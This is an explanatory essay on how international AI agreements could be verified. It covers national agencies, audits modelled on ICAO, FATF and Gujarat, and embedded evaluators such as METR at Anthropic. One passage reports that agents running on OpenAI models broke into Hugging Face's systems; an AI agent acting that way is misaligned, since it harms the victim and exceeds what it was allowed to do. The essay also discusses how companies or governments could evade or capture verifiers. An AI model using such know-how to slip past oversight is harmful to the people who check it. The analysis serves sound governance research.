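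Even a gift on these terms would cause a problem for the rule between the United States and China, because China could reasonably ask why its laboratories should be inspected by an agency that needed an American company's money to start. An escrow condition that required matching money from Chinese companies might help, but the Chinese government has considerable power over those companies, so their contribution would reassure the United States less than it would reassure China. Regular contributions from many governments would take longer to arrange and would leave the agency exposed to the kind of pressure that Bustani alleged, but they would not give either country's companies financial influence over the inspectors.

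## National agencies that check their own industry

Each country's own agency could check the AI companies there, while an international body checked only the agency. The international body would then need fewer AI engineers and less access to secret data centres. Aviation and financial supervision already work roughly like this. This suits governments that want to keep foreigners out of their laboratories, but it relies on an agency that belongs to one of the parties to the agreement.

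### Direct and indirect verification

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls verification direct when a state or a central international institution examines another state's conduct in detail for itself. Verification is indirect when another layer of regulation, usually a national agency, stands in between. The distinction depends on access, not on who employs the inspectors. An IAEA inspector verifies directly when measuring uranium, as does CAISI when it downloads a Chinese model and tests it. But if CAISI examined an American laboratory's training run and an international secretariat reviewed only CAISI's work, the secretariat would be verifying indirectly.

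Under the American-Chinese rule on training runs, a secretariat with direct access would read the chip records of a Chinese cluster itself. With indirect access, a Chinese agency would read them, and the secretariat would check whether the agency has a legal right to see the records, employs enough engineers to understand them and acts on what it finds.

Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information. Provers are likely to prefer indirect verification because a national agency can shield their most prized secrets. The United States and China would each be both verifier and prover, so each would like to inspect the other directly but be inspected indirectly. They can't both have that, so the terms would depend on whether they worry more about the other side cheating or spying.

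### How jurisdictional certification would work

The most detailed plan for indirect verification of AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call it jurisdictional certification, because the international body certifies countries and not companies. It would work as follows:

1. A group of states agrees on minimum safety standards and founds an International AI Organization (IAIO).
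2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a domestic regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The regulator licenses large AI models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use.
4. The IAIO examines the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, then certifies the country or declines to.
5. Certified states refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

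The licensing in the third step resembles the rule on training runs. A developer would tell the regulator in advance about its training procedure, data and hardware, and the regulator could check that the run took place on that hardware. Data centres would account for every advanced chip they bought and turn away unlicensed projects. The proposal's example thresholds are 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. With the chips from the earlier satellite example, a site of that size would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations but almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. A developer could still link several sites below the limit, so data centres would also report large training runs to help regulators notice.

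Enforcement is often weak in international agreements because each state hopes that another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so punishment would be the default and states would have to organise to avoid it. They admit that this would take more political will at the start, and that the scheme could collapse if a few large markets left. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says the scheme could begin with just a few major players.

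Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms. Countries with the leading laboratories would do their own monitoring, because an international body that examined those laboratories closely would probably spread their techniques. The IAIO would therefore monitor firms most directly in the countries where the most advanced training runs are least likely to happen.

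The trade penalty would also work better on some countries than on others. A small state that wants to sell software to Europe has a strong reason to seek a certificate. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less trade left to threaten, and few countries could do without American AI. Officials can also turn back an aeroplane more easily than they can trace which model a foreign supplier used.

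### What audits of aviation regulators have found

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is one of the models for the IAIO. It audits national aviation regulators and leaves oversight of airlines to them. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors used a standard list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions for which the auditors find its answer satisfactory. Auditors record a deficiency whenever they cannot get enough evidence of compliance, so the burden of proof falls on the country. An AI inspectorate could copy this rule, so that a regulator with no records for a cluster would lose marks even if nobody could show a violation there.

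ICAO has audited 187 countries since 1999. Among the 159 with enough data for a ten-year comparison, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, but some areas improved much more than others.

| What the regulator needs | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
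| Continuing inspection of the industry | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolution of known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Countries have found it easier to pass laws and train staff than to make airlines fix known problems. An AI certificate based mostly on a country's laws would therefore be a poor guide to what its regulator does when a large company breaks the rules.

When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 countries had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had declined, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that the audits help, but the declines mean that certificates can go out of date, and ICAO is slow to renew them. Its newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026), reports 20 audits and other checks in 2025, and seven postponements. At that pace, it would take nearly ten years to reach all 193 members once. Serkan Simitcioglu, who oversees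 the programme, said in the same newsletter that ICAO should consider a time limit for old results. An IAIO would have fewer important countries to visit, but AI changes too quickly for it to leave several years between visits.

ICAO relies on its members to enforce its standards. Trager and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators itself and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator falls short. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the audits began, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, and its figures cannot show how much each contributed.

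Indirect verification is easier in aviation for two reasons. Governments do not want their own airliners to crash, so an honest regulator serves their interests. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, also excludes military, customs and police aircraft. ICAO's audits are good evidence that an international body can measure a regulator's competence, but they have never tested whether a regulator would report violations by its own country's air force.

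### How countries review one another's financial controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from other countries review a member's laws and use 11 expected outcomes to judge how well they work in practice. The members then adopt the report together. In October 2026 they adopted reviews of the United States and Mexico, for publication in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Large powers therefore submit to this kind of review. A similar system for AI would also have the advantage of not needing a formal treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

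FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix the problems by set dates. The black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026. FATF asks others to take extra precautions with blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Each government decides what its own banks must do in response. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) stresses that an American bank's legal duties still come from American law.

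Côte d'Ivoire is an example of how the process can work. FATF put the country on the grey list in October 2024 because of weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. The government agreed to an action plan, strengthened its supervision of banks and increased prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF concluded that the plan was substantially complete and authorised a visit to check that the reforms were real. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that FATF took the country off the list that October. Foreign banks may examine a grey-listed country's transactions more closely, which adds delay and expense, so the government had a financial reason to act. But one case can't show how much of the reform would have happened without the listing, and leaving the list does not guarantee cheaper borrowing.

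The lists have had less effect on governments that can tolerate isolation. Iran and North Korea remain subject to countermeasures, and Myanmar has been on the black list since October 2022. Vietnam has been slow to carry out its plan, and FATF has given it until February 2027 to make tangible progress. A similar list for AI would probably influence countries that need foreign chips and customers, but would have little influence on a government that considered a secret model essential to its security.

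It is hard to tell how much politics affects the lists. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) gives the 22 names on the grey list in February 2026, and none was a full FATF member in its own right. That might reflect favouritism among the countries that make the decisions, but it might equally reflect weaker institutions elsewhere. In support of the second explanation, FATF's president said in October that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low rating, but reviewers from the same system gave those ratings, so the ratings are not independent evidence. Membership does not give complete protection, because FATF has previously grey-listed two members, Türkiye and South Africa. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, which was plainly a political decision, but Russia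 was on neither list in February 2026.

Peer reviewers also know that others will later review their own country, which may make them lenient. If an AI agreement used peer review, China would have good reason to distrust a panel of American allies, and the United States would likewise distrust a panel that China had chosen.

### The agencies that exist for AI

Harack and colleagues name the national AI safety institutes as an example of the intermediaries that indirect verification would use. Governments began setting up the institutes in 2023, mainly to test models and develop the science of testing, and few of them can compel a company to do anything.

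| Body | Legal power over developers | Access to models | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | By agreement with companies, sometimes before release; published weights | Part of the science and technology ministry |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (United States) | None of its own | By agreement with companies; published weights | Part of the Commerce Department |
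| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines | By legal right if necessary | Part of the European Commission |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can require security assessments and registration of public AI services | Through the approval process | State regulator closely tied to the Communist Party |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None | Through its member institutions | Network of research bodies with government backing |

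The British and American institutes have the most experience of testing leading models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites their joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But a company that lets an institute test a finished model doesn't have to show the institute every training run, and it can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Both institutes also answer to ministers, and American officials have used that control to pause public reports from CAISI, the American institute.

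The EU AI Office comes closest to the regulator that certification would need. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches that level or is about to. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office is also more independent of any one government than the other agencies. France could not order it to overlook a French company's training run, although it might lobby the Commission to do so.

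Chinese regulators have more power over companies than the British or American institutes do, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for internal use. To carry out the rule on training runs, China would have to extend its regulator's duties to cover training from the start, and the United States would have to give an agency comparable legal power.

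The institutes also cooperate through an international network, which ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests of the same models in different languages and on different tasks, partly to find out why their results differed. This work would help an agreement that required Japan to accept a British test result. However, China was not a founding member, and the network has no authority to audit its members.

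*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have signed arrangements to cooperate on AI regulation or recognise each other's certificates. Such arrangements spare companies from repeating tests abroad, but they are weak evidence that an agency would tell a foreign government about a violation by its own government.

### When the government wants the forbidden run

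If China's leaders ordered a laboratory to carry out a secret training run above the threshold, the Chinese agency might not know about it, or might have orders to say nothing. Either way, it would report no violation. An American agency would be in the same position if the order came from the White House. Hans Blix, as head of the IAEA, made the point by comparing a notice that the owner of a house had inspected its lift with one from an outside inspector, which would carry more weight.

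How much this matters depends on who is likely to cheat. Suppose the Chinese agency judges companies acting on their own as accurately as the unbiased verifier in the earlier example, but never reports a violation its government ordered. American officials again start from a 20% chance of a violation.

| Share of violations that the government orders | Chance of a violation after an all-clear |
|---|---|
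| None | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 12.6% |
| 90% | 19.3% |

If companies would do most of the cheating, the agency's all-clear is still useful. If 90% of the cheating would be on government orders, the all-clear only lowers Washington's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to 19.3%. Having excellent engineers and staff who are entirely honest about companies would not change that last figure.

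An international audit of the agency would not solve the problem. Suppose an ICAO-style audit has 700 applicable questions, and the agency fails only one because it has no authority over military clusters. The agency would score 99.9%. The auditors could treat that one question as decisive, but they still would not know what was happening in those clusters.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI rules often exclude defence and national security. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems that developers supply exclusively for those purposes. Governments often regulate this work through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rules exist. Trager and colleagues also leave military and intelligence AI out of their proposal. They argue that private companies build most leading models, that the serious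 risks will probably appear first in civilian AI, and that military agreements will take longer. These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but the exclusion leaves the government's own training runs unchecked.

A national agency could still make it harder for its own government to cheat. Its engineers might notice unexplained chips or power use, so the government would have to deceive them or let them in on the secret, and each extra person who knows is a possible whistleblower. The proposal also includes an optional international register, kept by the IAIO, of who owns advanced chips and where they are. If China had bought or made 500,000 covered chips and its agency could account for only 400,000, other governments would have grounds to ask about the rest. But the register would need reliable figures from chip factories, some of which would be in China.

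### Which agreements could rely on a national agency

Indirect verification is reasonable where each government wants the rule followed at home, regardless of what other governments do. Most governments would like their companies to protect model weights from thieves, report serious accidents and avoid helping terrorists make weapons. But they may be lax about it, because strict rules cost money and may slow their own companies down. Audits and trade penalties suit this kind of laxity, as they do in aviation. Rules on testing models before public release are also easier to check, because outsiders can test a model once it is on sale and compare their results with the agency's.

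Verification by national agencies is a bad basis for agreements that forbid something a government may secretly want. Limits on military AI are the clearest case. A pause in training or a cap on model size would be nearly as difficult to verify this way, because a state that secretly carried on might gain a lead over everyone who complied. For these agreements, the other parties need some direct access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections of data centres can often make up for missing technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) imagines an international agency first auditing compliance with common standards, and states later admitting its auditors to their data centres. The second step would be harder, because a government that had joined on the understanding that foreigners would stay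 out could refuse to admit them.

The rule between the United States and China falls between these groups. Because it does not limit large runs, a government gives up less by complying than it would under a cap. National agencies could probably check the ordinary commercial runs, which would be most of them, but they could not reassure the other side about runs that a government had ordered or chosen to protect. The two governments also could not safely exempt national-security work from the rule, because the same laboratories and clusters often serve both commercial and national-security customers. With such an exemption, either government could keep a commercial run from being checked by its agency by signing a defence contract for it.

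## Private and non-profit verifiers

If the United States and China do not trust each other's agencies, they could use a verifier that belongs to neither government. A third-party verifier is separate from both the prover and the state that relies on the result, and a private one is a company or a non-profit. Private verifiers can pay engineers market salaries and start work before diplomats finish a treaty. But they need income and access, and the organisation under inspection is usually best placed to provide both.

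An inspectorate could hire a private verifier as a contractor, or governments could accredit one to audit companies on their behalf. A private group could also act as a watchdog without any official role. All three arrangements already exist in other fields.

### Contractors, accredited auditors and watchdogs

The UN hired inspection firms for its Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil between 1996 and 2003 and spend most of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Saybolt, a Dutch firm, measured the oil exports. Lloyd's Register, a British firm, and later the Swiss firm Cotecna checked arriving goods against their paperwork. The UN chose the firms and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue, which also funded UNMOVIC.

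Iraq cheated despite the inspections. Cotecna's inspectors confirmed that shipments matched their documents, but they were not responsible for judging prices, and Iraq took kickbacks from suppliers who had inflated theirs. In 2005 an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, estimated Iraq's illicit income from kickbacks and oil surcharges at about $1.8 billion. In 2001 a tanker twice took on extra oil after Saybolt had measured its cargo, and US Senate investigators later presented evidence that Iraq had bribed one of the firm's inspectors. A firm that read chip records for a joint American-Chinese secretariat would run the same risks. It might miss violations outside its contract, and its staff could be bribed even if the firm's income was secure.

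The main treaty on safety at sea makes each country responsible for inspecting the ships that fly its flag. Many countries have few surveyors, so they authorise private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register or DNV, to inspect ships and issue the certificates that the treaty requires. Each country remains responsible for the result. This arrangement has lasted for decades and is probably the closest precedent for a private body doing a government's treaty work.

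The weakness of ship classification is that the shipowner usually picks and pays the classification society, and can move to a less demanding one. When the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in 1999, it had valid certificates from the Italian society RINA, which French courts later convicted for its part in the pollution. Foreign port authorities reduce this problem because they can inspect visiting ships themselves, detain them, and publish the records of each flag and society. Data centres don't travel between countries, so an AI agreement would have to create this second check deliberately.

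The Landmine Monitor is an unofficial watchdog for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which has no inspectorate and whose members report on their own stockpiles and clearance work. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-profits, set up the Monitor in 1998 to publish its own findings on every country, including those outside the treaty. Its researchers use public records, interviews and field visits. They have no right to enter military bases, but governments can't stop them from publishing. Governments that support the ban provide much of the Monitor's funding.

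In 2013, Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, publicised evidence that Yemeni government forces had laid mines near the capital in 2011. Yemen acknowledged a violation of the Mine Ban Treaty that November. The campaign wants mines eliminated, so it is not neutral, but it can support its accusations with casualties, photographs and the mines themselves. An AI watchdog could buy satellite images of data centres, test published models and protect whistleblowers, but it would seldom have physical evidence of a secret training run.

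### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In both shipping and the pollution audits of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the inspected business hired the inspector, which created a conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

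Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

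The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, four things changed during 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the audit.
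4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in the control group. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range.

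Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings in the control group within the limits, and the auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that the audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

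The results resemble the earlier example of a verifier captured by the prover. The auditors reported far too few violations, though the ones they reported were presumably real. If they all were, about 34% of the auditors' all-clears under the old system were false, compared with 8% under the new one.

More truthful reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so a bad report could have serious consequences.

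### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment is unusually strong evidence that the way auditors get work and pay affects what they report. It also gives reason to doubt that certification is enough, since the auditors who filed the false reports were certified. But it tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how well any one would work alone. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. A plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if no one repeated the readings, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool would therefore rely on much weaker evidence.

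Random assignment would also be harder with fewer organisations. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, and a firm that offended one plant could find work at many others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and few evaluators have the skill to examine them. If only three evaluators were qualified, a company could build close relationships with all of them. An evaluator might also hesitate to offend a company that controlled much of its future work.

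Repeat measurements would suit some AI rules better than others. Under the rule on training runs, a second team could recount the chip-hours from preserved records, much as the Gujarat engineers sampled the same chimney. But the engineers took their own samples, whereas a team that recounts from altered records will get the same wrong total as the first team. Disagreements about whether a model was dangerous would be harder to settle, because two competent teams might choose different tests.

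The larger difference is that Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings and could punish the plants. In an agreement between states, the government assigning the auditors might itself have ordered the violation. The experiment supports using random assignment and a central pool to protect against companies, but provides little evidence on whether they would protect against governments.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

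In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. As the first step, each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products.

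Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority that the bank can't dismiss, while Anthropic chose its evaluators and admits them voluntarily. Amodei put coordination with authoritarian governments last in his plan and warned that compliance would be hard to verify.

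*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would be able to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. A few days later, OpenAI promised outside assessors "editorial independence". In contract negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, although Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

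The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures discussed included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Either measure could make evaluators less independent. Employees may speak less openly to evaluators when a colleague is in the room, and an evaluator that can work inside only one company at a time has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

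More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for control over their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, also called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access.

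Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

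Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that reviewed the chemical and biological weapons section of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which gives evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they examine, but Anthropic decides who qualifies and for which tier.

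Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The lack of access to the architecture could matter for the American-Chinese rule, because a common way to estimate a training run's size starts from the model's parameter count. An evaluator who did not have that count would have to work from the chip records.

### Paid by donors, dependent on access

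METR's income does not come from the companies it evaluates. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund it and that it accepts no payment for evaluations. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is not under financial pressure to please clients. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and tokens, in effect free use of their AI. METR uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company could damage its work by withdrawing it.

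An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how this dependence can affect a report. Agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to find out what had happened. They planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

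OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually received. But according to The Indian Express, they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

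Even without a threat from OpenAI, METR and Redwood had a reason to soften their report, because they wanted future investigations to take place and a harsh report might have made those less likely. A treaty secretariat that wants its agreement to survive has a similar reason. Guaranteed access would remove much of the pressure, because the next company could not refuse an investigation after reading the last report.

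METR has criticised companies that give it access. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected that a staff survey had few respondents and imprecise questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked one way AI research could accelerate. Anthropic later gave METR more access. This suggests that one unwelcome review need not end a relationship, although Anthropic has advertised its openness more than most companies and may be an exception.

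### What METR found at Anthropic, and what the company removed

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the data covered training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the assessment began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the redactions followed older terms.

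METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, though this was also very uncertain.

Access improved METR's estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that the company had not released. METR could also see which internal evidence was weak. In informal polls, Anthropic employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these guesses very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because individual speed does not measure the speed of the whole company.

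METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. An inspector who counted only chip-hours, as under the American-Chinese rule, would therefore have missed it.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In its statement on the redactions, METR said it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It also included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. However, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

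In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the decision by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. The danger is real, and a verifier that published such details would spread techniques that a treaty's members might want to contain. But a capable company could use the same argument to justify hiding nearly anything it does, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell whether Anthropic applied it too broadly.

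Companies that can withhold evidence do not always redact heavily. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment concerned how Anthropic makes better models, information that is far more valuable to a competitor. A verifier of large training runs would need much the same kind of evidence.

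The credibility of METR's November findings depends partly on what Anthropic wanted METR to find. Evidence of rapid progress might have attracted investors to the company's planned public share sale, but it was also awkward for its chief executive, who had just called for a slowdown. The estimate of a doubling therefore does not clearly run against Anthropic's interests. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic is unlikely to have arranged that criticism of itself, so the criticism is credible even to someone who suspects that the company had too much influence over METR.

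### Accords, licences and levels of assurance

Outside evaluation is also part of a national commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in late September 2026. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the results.

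The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. An executive order of 29 September set a 60-day deadline, but only for proposing a federal definition of "super intelligence". The companies have therefore agreed to be audited, but they still decide who the auditors are and how they work. The Indian Express quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who warned that without common standards, control over access gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report.

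Licensing could take some of that control away. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the American non-profit Fathom, promotes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licensed expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Companies that choose to take part gain a trusted mark and more legal certainty. Fathom says that a bipartisan draft in Congress and several leading AI companies are converging on independent verification, but Fathom has spent two years developing this model and has a stake in its success. It refuses corporate donations and relies on philanthropists.

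Agreement on the principle has not settled who may do the work. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, published by Politico in October 2026, that would let evaluators operate without a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Licensing lets a regulator exclude incompetent evaluators and remove dishonest ones. Open entry avoids delay and could produce more evaluators, which random assignment would need. It also means the government cannot punish an evaluator for an embarrassing report by revoking its licence. American officials have already interfered with the publications of their own testing agency.

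The Gujarat auditors were certified and still filed false reports, so whether evaluators are licensed may matter less than who chooses them. If companies can choose among licensed firms, lenient firms will attract more business. A regulator might do better to assign evaluators from an open list than to license them and let companies choose.

A foreign government also cannot tell from a licence how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI assurance levels to indicate thoroughness. Level 1 covers audits of limited length that resemble the best current outside evaluations. Level 2 requires deeper access to non-public information and is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 3 would give more confidence than level 2. Level 4 would involve continuous verification that could withstand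 deliberate deception by the company, and is meant to be strong enough for international agreements. AVERI promotes auditing but does not plan to carry out audits itself, so it would not profit directly from stricter levels.

Two governments could use the levels to write a required standard into a treaty without naming a firm. The United States could accept a level 2 audit for accident-reporting rules and insist on level 4 for training runs. But nobody has shown that level 4 is achievable. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said its own practices at the time would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

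| Arrangement | Who pays the verifier | Who chooses it | Who may publish | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | The regulator requires an audit; the plant knows the dates |
| Gujarat, new rules | A central pool | A random draw | The same as before | The same, with surprise re-checks |
| METR's November assessment | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
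| METR as embedded evaluator | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, after narrower redactions | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Left to the company | The company | Left to the company and auditor | The company |
| Fathom's licensed bodies | Presumably the company | The company, from a licensed pool | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Presumably the company, on standard terms | Presumably the company | Full report to the board; summary to the public | The company, with less discretion at higher levels |

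METR's donor funding solves the payment problem about as well as Gujarat's central pool did, since in both cases the money came from outside the inspected industry. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluator and can deny it access. A law could guarantee evaluators access and let a public body assign them, without requiring the company to reveal more secrets to the public.

### Could a private body verify a state?

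METR could learn a lot about an American company's training runs. Verifying an agreement between governments requires more, because a government might order a secret run or stop a company from cooperating. A private verifier cannot obtain a search warrant, enter a military site or fine anyone. It also lacks the security clearance to see classified work, and the Chinese government would regard a Californian non-profit as American, whoever funded it.

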